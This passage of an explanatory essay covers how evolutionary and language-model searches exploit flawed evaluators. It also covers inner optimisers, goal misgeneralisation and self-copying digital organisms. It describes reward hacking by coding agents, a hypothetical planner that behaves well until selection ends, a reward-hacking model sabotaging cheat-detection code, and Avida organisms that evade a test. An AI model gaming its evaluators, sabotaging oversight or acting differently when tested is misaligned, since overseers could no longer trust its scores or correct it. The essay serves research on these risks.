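Also in 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable that stops an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. The software set the pressure on two drums attached to the cable, and the aim was to stop the aircraft quickly without straining it or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the search, so he suspected the simulator. It stored force as a number with a maximum size, and any force above that maximum rolled over to zero. The evaluator scored zero force as perfectly gentle braking, so some of the most violent solutions got perfect scores. Feldt could not have found this error by rereading the fitness function, which correctly rewarded low forces.

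We can't use these accounts to estimate how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions. They think the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. Lehman adds that researchers usually correct the fitness function before they run the published experiment, so most of the failures never appear in print.

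### How much of the winning score is real?

Even without a dramatic flaw, the highest score usually exaggerates. Suppose that for every candidate

score = quality + error

where quality is what the user wants. Let quality and error be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The user tests n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

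As in the example of the reality gap, half of the winner's score is error on average. The reason is that quality and error have the same distribution, so nothing about a high total suggests that one contributed more than the other, and their expected contributions must be equal. If their variances differ, the general rule for normal distributions is

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

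If the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of the quality, the fraction is only a tenth. The table shows the expected results when errors and quality have equal variances, in standard deviations of quality above the average candidate.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality of the best candidate present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
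| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

A user who trusts the score will expect the winner to be twice as good as it is, and will usually miss the best candidate. With errors like these, strong selection is wasteful but not dangerous, because the winner from a million candidates is still better than the winner from a thousand.

### When stronger selection makes the result worse

This reassuring result depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A candidate that scores 8 might have a quality of 4 and an error of 4, or a quality of 0 and an error of 8. With normal distributions, the first combination is about nine million times as likely as the second, so a very high score is good evidence of high quality.

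In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, large values are much more common than in a normal one. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x², while quality is still normally distributed. An error above 8 then occurs once in 64 candidates, but a quality above 4 occurs only once in about 32,000. Nearly every candidate with a very high score therefore has ordinary quality and a large error. As the user tests more candidates, the winning score keeps rising, but beyond some point the winner's expected quality falls back towards the average.

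Bugs in an evaluator can easily produce errors of this kind, because real designs have physical or mathematical limits and a faulty calculation may return almost any number. For a simple model, suppose one candidate in 10,000 contains an exploit that adds a random bonus of up to a million points, and the evaluator measures all the others perfectly. If any candidate tested has an exploit, the winner will almost certainly be the one with the largest bonus, and its expected quality is only average, which is 0. So

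winner's expected quality ≈ 0.9999ⁿ × expected quality of the best of n

| Candidates | Chance that at least one has an exploit | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

Testing a million candidates in this model is no better than picking one at random, and much worse than testing a thousand. The scores only go up, so the user gets no warning unless a score looks impossible.

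The table also assumes that the user generates all the candidates independently and chooses once. An evolutionary search copies its winners, so exploits spread. Among a million candidates, about 100 would have an exploit. If the top-scoring 1 per cent become parents and their offspring inherit their traits, 1 per cent of the next generation has an exploit. Those candidates then fill the top 1 per cent, so every parent from then on has an exploit.

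Heavy tails don't always ruin a search. If a few designs really are far better than the rest and the scoring errors are modest, stronger selection finds those designs. The result depends on whether quality or error has the more extreme values, which the user may not know in advance.

### Exploits by language models

A language model that writes whole programs has many more ways to interfere with its evaluator than a mutation that changes one of an antenna's twelve coordinates, which can't alter the simulator. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tested this in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, using the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. Their system, Vesper, uses coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run programs and correct their own mistakes before submitting a candidate.

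Without a check for exploits, the stronger of the two models produced scores above 10 billion. The best real packings score about 2.636, and none can exceed 2.88. The circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, so π(r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, which limits the score to √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

In other runs, a second agent reviewed every candidate and rejected those that exploited the evaluator. It rejected 7.8 per cent of the stronger model's candidates in one setting and 16.6 per cent in another, but none from the weaker model. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. That is plausible, but they tested only two models on one task, with two runs in each setting. The reviewer was always the weaker model, so it may have missed some exploits. However, the weaker model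 also produced no impossible scores in runs without a reviewer, which suggests that it did produce fewer extreme exploits.

Other teams have reported exploits in practical work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a three-month study in which eleven mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments, and calls reward hacking a frequent failure. One mathematician found that AlphaEvolve had written a new type of list and redefined its length. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "cheating phenomenon" that sometimes arose when an evaluator replaced a condition on infinitely many points with a check on a few. For example, if a function must never be negative, the evaluator might test it only at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at all these points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them.

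*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports on searches for better algorithms in computer systems. In one search, for code that detects failures in a group of cooperating AI agents, some candidates scored higher by skipping a required stage. For the same study, a language model classified the failures in 420 recorded attempts. About a third were programs that didn't run properly, and roughly half were searches that stopped making progress. The remaining sixth or so included reward hacking and three other kinds of flawed solution, so reward hacking was far from the most common failure.

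An example comes from Google's safety research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to generate and test about 2,500 designs for *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. While setting up such searches, the researchers had to investigate why results on separate data lagged behind the scores the search was optimising, and one problem they encountered was unintentional reward hacking.

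A blind search can find a flaw in its scorer only by chance, but an agent that can read the scorer and reason about it could work out where the flaw is and write a candidate to exploit it.

### Harm that a good score may not prevent

Reward hacking is one of five safety problems in Lehman's chapter, which applies a list that Amodei and colleagues drew up in 2016 for machine learning in general. The running example is an office-cleaning robot with an evolved controller. If the fitness function rewards every mess the robot cleans up, the robot may learn to make messes. But the robot can also cause trouble when the fitness function describes the task correctly.

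A robot evolved to clean an office might do it well but break a vase on the way, because nobody included the vase in the fitness function. Amodei calls this a *negative side effect*. The designer of a fitness function would have to anticipate every fragile object, which nobody has to do when asking a colleague to clean a room. Lehman points out that researchers seldom meet this problem because they usually evolve robots in simple worlds that contain only walls and whatever the task requires. A good record in such worlds is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would be safe in an office.

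A search needs thousands of tests, and inspecting the carpet thoroughly after each one would take a lot of work, so the designer will probably use an easier measure. A robot scored on the amount of dirt it collects might knock over a plant to collect more. If a person just glances at the room, the robot may score well by hiding the mess under a rug. Lehman suggests using accurate inspections only now and then, and training a model to estimate their results the rest of the time. This reduces the work, but the estimate then becomes the score, and the search can exploit the model's errors.

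Learning itself can also be dangerous. A fitness penalty for broken vases has no effect on selection until a robot has broken one. A safe parent can also have unsafe offspring, since a small mutation can make a walking robot fall. If one mutated controller in a thousand damages the robot, 20,000 tests on real hardware would cause about 20 accidents. Simulation prevents only the accidents that the simulator represents correctly. Lehman thinks safe exploration may be impossible without human help, because somebody has to supply an accurate model of the dangers, label examples of them, or step in when the robot is about to do something harmful.

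Finally, conditions may change after the search ends, as they did when Thompson opened the laboratory windows. Lehman says that researchers in evolutionary robotics often test a controller only in the situations used to evolve it, so they may have little idea how badly it would behave elsewhere. He suggests, among other things, evolving a wide variety of test situations to expose a controller's weaknesses. This would suit methods such as MAP-Elites, though the search can find only weaknesses that its simulator can represent.

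### What the remedies cost

Researchers usually respond to an exploit by patching the fitness function and running the search again. This worked for Sims, but a patch can create a new loophole. In later work described by Lehman and colleagues, Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Some of their scores were nearly ten times higher than before.

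In another project, a search put all the atoms in a physicists' model of carbon at a single point. The physicists patched the model, but the next run broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI agents generally, where each fix tends to move the gaming to something nobody is monitoring.

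Exact verification, such as the test for the 48-multiplication scheme, is the best protection where it is possible, but the test must cover everything the user wants. GenProg's tests correctly checked the order of the output but accepted an empty list. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry, and the most time-consuming part of the project was revising the set-up until the score matched the mathematical goal.

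Many goals have no exact test, and formal proofs are hard to produce. For one family of constructions in three dimensions, Tao and his colleagues used two other AI systems to write a proof and convert it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult to convert, so they checked it by hand.

Held-out tests, which the search never uses for selection, give a more accurate estimate of the winner's quality. In the model with normal errors, the winner among 1,000 candidates scores 4.58, but a fresh test with an independent error would average 2.29, the winner's true expected quality. *Barbarians at the Gate* used a version of this for scheduling jobs on cheap cloud computers that the provider can withdraw at any time. The search saw 30 per cent of the recorded availability data, and the paper reported final results on the full set. This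 was only a partial safeguard, because the full set included that 30 per cent. The paper also found that a search restricted to a narrow pattern of availability produced policies that did worse on other patterns.

A held-out test can't detect a flaw that it shares with the original test. If Feldt had tried his braking software on a hundred new aircraft in the same simulator, the forces might still have overflowed to zero. The test is also no longer independent if the user keeps adjusting the search until the held-out result looks good. Some digital organisms have evolved to behave differently in a test environment.

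Using several evaluators reduces error if they make different mistakes. With k independent evaluators of the kind in the normal model, the winner's expected quality is

√(k/(k + 1)) × expected quality of the best of n

if the user averages their scores. For 1,000 candidates, four evaluators raise it from 2.29 to 2.90. A single evaluator would need roughly 30,000 candidates to do as well, so 4,000 tests can replace about 30,000. But averaging gives little protection against a bug. If one of the four returns 10 billion, the average is still about 2.5 billion. The lowest score is safer, because an exploit then has to fool every evaluator, although this also rejects good designs that one of them underrates. Nor do several simulators help much if they all use the same faulty code.

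A second language model can act as an additional evaluator, but it uses part of the search budget. In Vesper's basic setting, the reviewer cut the number of candidates that the stronger model could produce on the same budget from 452 to 338. The results don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that the reviewer improved this model's search. The best valid score in the basic setting was 2.63599 with or without the reviewer, and in the other setting it was lower with the reviewer. For the runs without a reviewer, the team discarded scores above 3 at the end. That rule uses almost none of the budget, but it would miss an exploit that added only 0.01.

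People can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve usually looked at pictures and at the objects the programs constructed instead of the code, since a program could be more than a thousand lines long. They often started with a short run, looked for exploits, changed the evaluator and started again. In AlphaEvolve, a language model also checked each experiment beforehand for known kinds of loophole. This helped, but new ones still appeared during the runs.

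Inspecting solutions takes time and the right expertise. In one case that Lehman and colleagues collected, a search for underground rock structures produced layouts with excellent scores. The experimenters were delighted until a specialist saw that the layouts made no geological sense. It is therefore more practical to inspect the finalists than the whole population.

The user can also restrict the search or make it less aggressive. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that language models exploited evaluators more often, and in subtler ways, when they could rewrite a whole file than when they could make only limited edits. Restricting edits is easy and prevents changes to code that doesn't need to change, but it rules out solutions that require a larger redesign.

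Lehman mentions algorithms that look for a good enough result instead of the highest score. In the exploit model with a million candidates, a user could choose at random from the top 1 per cent instead of taking the winner. About 100 of these 10,000 candidates have an exploit, so the user would pick one with an exploit only 1 per cent of the time. The expected quality of the pick would be about 2.64, compared with 0 for the top scorer and 4.86 for the best candidate present. But this works only if the selection happens once. If the search picks its parents at random from the top 1 per cent in every generation, all the selected candidates have an exploit after two rounds, so the user's final choice will have one too.

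## Could a much larger search produce general intelligence with goals of its own?

Natural selection is as blind as the search that produced Sims's falling towers, yet it produced people, who plan years ahead, often for things unrelated to reproduction. If a much larger computer search could do the same, its user might get a system with goals that nobody chose.

### The argument from natural evolution

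*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines an argument summarised by the philosopher David Chalmers. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, so people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

Some people defend this by saying that a problem blind evolution could solve can't be extremely hard, so engineers should be able to solve it too, though not necessarily by evolutionary search. This argument needs separate evidence that engineers are good at such problems. Others say that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution with genetic algorithms. That claim is about evolutionary search itself, and one can check it with rough arithmetic.

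### How much computing would it take?

Selection needs a score for every candidate, and scoring an intelligent animal probably means running its brain. Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimated how many neurons (nerve cells) a computer would have to simulate. They took 10^19 insects alive at any time, gave each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. That makes 10^25 neurons. To repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must run them a billion times faster than life, so

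operations per second = 10^25 × 10^9 × operations per neuron per second

An operation here is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The last factor is very uncertain. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million, and more detailed ones take up to ten thousand times more. Models that treat groups of neurons together need a hundred to a thousand times fewer operations than the simple model. Shulman and Bostrom estimate a total of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, although with these inputs the range should start at about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16.

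Bostrom repeated the range in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence reading group 3*, an online discussion of the book, Paul Christiano remarked that even $500 billion would buy only about 10^20 operations per second for a year. The bottom of the range is at least ten billion times higher.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when a company could afford to train an AI system with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's. One of her estimates, the *evolution anchor*, is the total computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations per second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Neurons first appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which is about 10^16 seconds. So

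total operations = 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41

Human brains make little difference. Cotra estimates that seven billion of them perform 7 × 10^24 operations per second, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and there were no people for almost all of this period.

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI's figures in July 2026, was for xAI's Grok 4. Companies often keep these numbers secret, so there may be larger runs. The table converts Shulman and Bostrom's speeds into yearly totals.

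| Estimate | Total operations | Multiple of the Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low | 3 × 10^38 | 600 billion |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 200 trillion |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

By Cotra's estimate, training Grok 4 took as much computing as about 50 seconds of evolution. Epoch AI reports that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach 10^41 operations in about twenty years, but nobody could pay for it unless prices fell enormously. If a run of Grok 4's size cost $100 million, 10^41 operations at the same price per operation would cost about 200 million times the world's yearly economic output.

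Cotra did not think so much would be necessary. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, she gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast. She kept another 10 per cent for the possibility that all her biological estimates were too low.

### Intelligence may have been a lucky accident

Shulman and Bostrom mainly object that these sums assume evolution would succeed again. Small improvements might lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life might end up with intelligence. Or intelligence might require so much luck that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this *observation selection effect*, our existence may tell us very little about the odds. If the odds are as low as one in 10^1000, even 10^41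 operations would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose somebody tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 per cent are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you should also treat your existence as evidence for possibilities with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you see your room number, which cancels the effect of seeing it, so heads and tails are equally likely.

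With self-sampling alone, the fact that we evolved doesn't help us tell whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. With self-indication, the odds that it is easy rise by a factor of 10^1000, because there would be that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence, and it would be rash to rely on it when estimating how much computing a search would need.

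Other animals are better evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved good memories and tool use, as did crows and elephants. We could have existed even if octopuses were stupid, so their abilities count against the idea that every step towards intelligence required extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once and may have taken such luck. Only humans reached human-level intelligence, although they may have prevented later rivals from evolving by taking over the niche.

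*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects published criticisms of Cotra's figure. In one of them, Ege Erdil allows for luck of this kind by multiplying the figure by up to a million, which would raise it to as much as 10^47.

### The animals need a world

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objects that Cotra counted only the computation done by neurons. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees and touches, so a computer must also simulate the animal's surroundings, just as a program that learns Go must keep track of the board.

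Simulating the environment might add almost nothing to the computation required. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs around 5 × 10^11 operations per second. Running one such world for the whole of evolution would take 5 × 10^27 operations, a tiny amount compared with 10^41. However, a single game world could hardly hold 10^21 worms. At the other extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 10^60 operations for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. They tried to narrow this range by looking for the simplest world that could produce intelligence, but gave up after about fifteen hours.

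Erdil tried to avoid the problem by starting from the energy the Earth has received from the Sun. If nature had used all of it to compute as efficiently as physics allows, it could have performed 10^45 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt assumed the efficiency of a human body instead and got 2 × 10^40, a little below Cotra's total. However, these are limits on how much computing nature could have done, and a computer might need to do more to imitate nature. For example, accurately simulating a falling leaf takes far more computation than the leaf itself performs.

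Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a realistic simulation of Earth would be the best place to evolve intelligence. A designer could build a simpler world that tests reasoning directly. Robots in the real world would need no simulated surroundings, but they would operate in real time, so Shulman and Bostrom think important parts of evolution might take millions of years.

### How much could engineers save?

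Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and also favoured resistance to parasites, quick maturity and low energy use. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had already killed their carriers many times. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid much of this waste, but they can't say whether doing so would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra adds that population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, and were probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

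She also compares evolution with AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft. AlphaStar took about 10^23 operations to train, and by her estimate evolution performed that many in less than a second. If machine learning were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. This is good evidence that rerunning evolution would be very inefficient, at least for the skills that machine learning already handles well. But AlphaStar learned mainly by gradient descent, so it doesn't show that evolutionary search can be as efficient.

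The most important shortcut is to start from a pretrained model instead of a worm. Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy needed only 30 copies per round because gradient descent had already brought the model close to good solutions. Gradient-based training has also improved faster than Cotra expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her forecast, reports that better methods tripled the value of each operation every year, while she had expected an annual gain of about 30 per cent.

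So nobody is likely to produce general intelligence by replaying evolution from the beginning with anything like present computers. An evolutionary search that modifies pretrained models, or the programs that train them, is much more realistic. The estimates above don't apply to the computation this would need, because most of the work would be done before the search began.

### When would selection favour a planner?

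*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes between a product that results from optimisation and a product that itself optimises. The ST5 antenna is only the result of a search. A product that runs its own search or plans ahead is an *inner optimiser*, which the paper calls a *mesa-optimiser*. The paper calls the search that produced it the *base optimiser*.

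By this definition, inner optimisers already exist. Sander's evolved program searches for circle packings, and AlphaEvolve's program searched for the weights of the 48-multiplication scheme. These programs aren't a concern because people can read their objectives in the code, and the objectives involve only circles and matrices. A large neural network, however, might contain an objective that nobody wrote or can read.

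Planning is most useful when the tests vary too much for a fixed set of answers. Suppose an evolutionary search scores robots on how quickly they leave a maze. If the maze is always the same, a memorised list of turns works perfectly and planning only wastes time. But a maze on a 10 × 10 grid has 180 possible inside walls, which allow about 10^54 layouts, far too many for a robot to store an answer for each. A short program that explores possible routes in the robot's memory before it moves can solve all of them, so it would score far better on new mazes.

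Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect varied tasks and limited storage to make inner optimisers more likely, and a limit on running time to make them less likely. The search also has to be able to reach one. If a partial planner scores no better than no planner, the landscape has the same kind of gap that stopped the single-parent algorithm, and a larger population may not help much.

### Why its goal might be different

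Suppose every maze in the search has a green lamp above the exit. A robot that plans a route to the exit and one that plans a route to green lamps behave identically and get the same score, so selection favours neither. The robot that looks for lamps may be more likely to evolve, because a colour is easier to detect than an exit. If somebody later puts a green lamp in a cupboard, this robot will plan a route to the cupboard as skilfully as it used to plan routes to the exit.

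The fitness function here could be exactly what the user wanted, whereas in specification gaming the score itself rewards the wrong result. Better scoring helps only if the tests include mazes where the lamp and the exit are in different places, and the user has to think of that beforehand. The lamp robot is also worse than a robot that breaks down in new conditions, because it can still plan but uses that ability for something else.

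Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed something similar in CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the trained player often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles competently on the way. The player may have had only a habit of running right, without any internal plan, so this is clearer evidence of a goal going wrong than of an inner optimiser.

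Hubinger and colleagues also describe a case in which more testing might not help. A planner could behave well during the search because it expects selection to change or discard it otherwise, and then pursue its own goal once it is in use. To do this, it must understand that it is under selection, care about what happens after the test, and expect the selection to end. An evolved robot controller does none of these things. In a classical evolutionary run, each candidate also exists only for its test, so it would have to care about what its descendants do. A search that starts from a language model is different, because the model's training data includes text about AI training, testing and safety.

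### The comparison with human beings

People are the best-known example of selection producing intelligent beings whose goals differ from what it favoured. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. It gave us desires for food, sex, safety, status and the company of our children because, for most of our history, those desires led to more surviving descendants. Then people invented contraception, which lets them have sex without having children. Many people understand what natural selection favoured and still don't adopt it as a goal. For example, hardly any men try to donate as much sperm as possible.

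Writers who worry about advanced AI, including Yudkowsky, conclude from this that even very long selection for a single result need not produce a mind that wants that result. They also conclude that a mismatch between the two may stay hidden until the mind is clever enough to change its circumstances, as people did when they invented the contraceptive pill.

### The case against the comparison

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, criticised the comparison in several essays in 2023, including *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow its good behaviour.) He mainly argued that evolution never trained a human mind. It selected genomes, which specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person then develops goals by learning during life. By Cotra's figures, a genome contains about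 750 megabytes of information and a brain has at least 10^14 connections, so the genome has only one bit for roughly every 17,000 connections. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a neural network's connections directly.

Developers can also check a model many times during training and correct it, whereas natural selection responds only to the overall outcome of a person's life. If a generation lasts 25 years, a person has about 800 million seconds in which to learn.

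Pope also argues that ancient and modern people are more like two training runs than one trained system tested in two environments, because people learn from the surroundings they grow up in. Yudkowsky had given ice cream as an example of something evolution didn't select for. Pope replies that people don't seek out ice cream until they have tasted it and found it rewarding. The lesson for a developer is then the fairly ordinary one that a system will learn to seek what it is rewarded for.

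Finally, our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them want it. A language model has concepts of honesty and helpfulness, and training can strengthen those. Jacob Cannell, another critic, argued in 2023 that human evolution has so far been successful as measured by genetic fitness, since there are about eight billion people.

### How well do the objections hold up?

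Pope is right that the human case does not predict what gradient descent will do to a neural network, because the two processes select different things at different speeds. But even if his account of how human goals arise is correct, selection for reproduction still produced capable planners who mostly don't aim to reproduce. Anyone who claimed that the product of a search always adopts the search's score as its goal would have to explain that. The human case shows that the goal and the score can differ, but it gives little idea how likely or how large the difference would be in an AI system.

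The point about two training runs is also less reassuring than it looks, because if a system keeps learning after its release, its goals will be shaped by surroundings the developer doesn't control. Cannell's eight billion people are the result of past birth rates, and in many countries people now have too few children to replace themselves. Selection may eventually favour people with a stronger wish for children, but that would take many generations, and a developer would want a system to have the right goal before it could act on the wrong one.

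Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, cites Oly Sourbut's conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent give the same results from the same starting point. This answers the objection that the two algorithms are too different to compare. It does not answer Pope's main objection, which is that natural selection changes a genome while gradient descent changes a mind.

If the search is evolutionary, the answer depends on what the genotype specifies. If each candidate is a full list of connection weights, as in Qiu's experiments, selection acts directly on the trained network and Pope's distinction still applies. If the genotype instead specifies how a system learns, the search has the same two levels as human evolution. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Esteban Real and others at Google, did this on a small scale. It began with empty programs, and mutation and selection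 produced some that trained a small neural network by gradient descent. Selection depended only on each network's accuracy after training, while the evolved rule determined what the training reduced. If a search like this produced a much more capable learner, the comparison with human evolution would be a reasonable warning.

The argument about concepts also depends on what the search starts with. A population of random networks has no concept of the user's wishes, just as our ancestors had no concept of genetics, but a population of language models does. The argument about supervision applies to evolutionary search as long as people run it, because they can stop after any generation, inspect the candidates and change the tests. Its weakness is that people can inspect an evolved product thoroughly and still not know how it works, as happened with Thompson's circuit.

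### A plan nobody asked for

A search can return something dangerous without an inner goal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that software that is only a tool for finding solutions to a stated problem could still be unsafe if it were powerful enough. He cites Thompson's circuit and the oscillator that worked as a radio as small examples of blind searches with surprising results.

Suppose a company searches billions of business plans, using a very accurate model of the economy to score each one by predicted profit. Some of the highest-scoring plans may include bribing a regulator, or installing software that stops anyone from cancelling the plan later. These steps score well because removing obstacles makes almost any goal easier to reach, even though nobody asked for them and neither the search nor the plan wants anything. If the candidates are programs, the winner may be an agent,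 because a program that watches events and responds to them will usually earn more than a fixed list of instructions.

This danger requires an evaluator that can predict how people and institutions will respond. The evaluators for antennas, circle packings and sorting programs can't, so a search that uses them would not favour plans for bribing anyone. A language model could serve as a crude substitute, but the search would probably exploit its mistakes long before finding a plan that worked in the real world. Bostrom's argument therefore becomes more serious as simulators of human affairs get better.

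He also warns that the search process itself, if sophisticated, may have to decide what to investigate next and how to divide its computing time, and might then look for more resources. Mutation and selection involve no such decisions. But in AgenticEvolve and Vesper, language models run experiments before they submit a candidate, so part of the search now chooses actions for their expected results. That part is an agent under the working definition, although its actions stay within the permissions the user gives it.

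### Experiments on planning and unintended goals

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for planning inside a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box can easily get stuck in a corner, so thinking ahead helps. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, using only reward, and nobody had programmed it to plan. Bush and colleagues could read where it was going to push the boxes from its internal activity. When they changed that activity, the network often followed the changed plan.

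This is strong evidence that training by score alone can produce a planner, although the network's designers helped by giving it a structure that could do several rounds of calculation before each move. Its plans also served the goal it was rewarded for, so the experiment supports the claim about inner optimisers but not the one about different goals.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) is more relevant to the question of goals. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials. When the training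 instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

The reward was the same with either set of instructions, so it did not by itself determine what the model learned to do elsewhere. This supports the general argument about scores and goals. But the result probably depends on pretraining, since a model must have learned from human writing that cheating goes with other bad behaviour. An evolutionary search that modifies language models could therefore show the same effect, unlike one that uses a population of random circuits.

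Evolutionary training may also be less prone to exploits in some settings. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on length. Under GRPO, the model began to produce short nonsense unless they added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Their evolution strategy did not need the penalty. They suggest this is because it rewards a group of slightly different models, so an exploit that works only with very exact parameters earns little reward.

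That explanation fits the mathematics of the method, which follows a blurred version of the landscape. But the blurring doesn't protect against an exploit that is easy to find and still works after small changes. Nor does it help in systems such as Vesper, where a language model writes the candidates and no parameters are perturbed. Qiu and colleagues' result also comes from one simple task, and they measured whether the answers made sense, not what the model would try to do in a new situation.

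## What happens when people no longer control the selection?

In all the computer searches described so far, people chose the score and wrote the program that made the copies. Evolution can happen without a chosen score or a separate copying program. If the candidates copy themselves, the ones that do it fastest soon outnumber the rest, whether or not anybody wants more of them.

### Programs that did nothing but copy themselves

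Around 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray built a digital world of this kind, called Tierra. He wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and put it in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Every program got a share of the processor's time, and random errors changed some of the copies. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest.

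Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. If copying time depends only on length, a parasite can make sixteen copies in the time its host needs for nine. But it can't copy itself without a host nearby, so parasites became rarer whenever they had crowded out too many hosts. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that hosts then evolved resistance, hyperparasites evolved that exploited the parasites, and cheats invaded groups of programs that had begun to cooperate.

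Ray had not rewarded parasitism, and a string of 45 instructions can't intend anything. Selection for copying can therefore produce exploitation without planning or inner goals. However, Ray had made parasitism easy by letting each program run its neighbours' instructions. Avida, a later system, gives every digital organism its own protected memory, so organisms can't exploit each other this way. People who set up an environment still influence what evolves in it, even if they don't pick the winners.

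### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, found that it can be hard to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. Programs in Avida earn extra processor time by performing logical tasks, which lets them copy themselves faster. For one study Ofria wanted copying speeds to stay constant, so he had the system test every mutant in isolation and delete any that copied itself faster than its parent.

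Lehman and colleagues, in their 2018 collection of surprising results, report that copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test to use the same random mixture of inputs as the main environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time, and one that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing.

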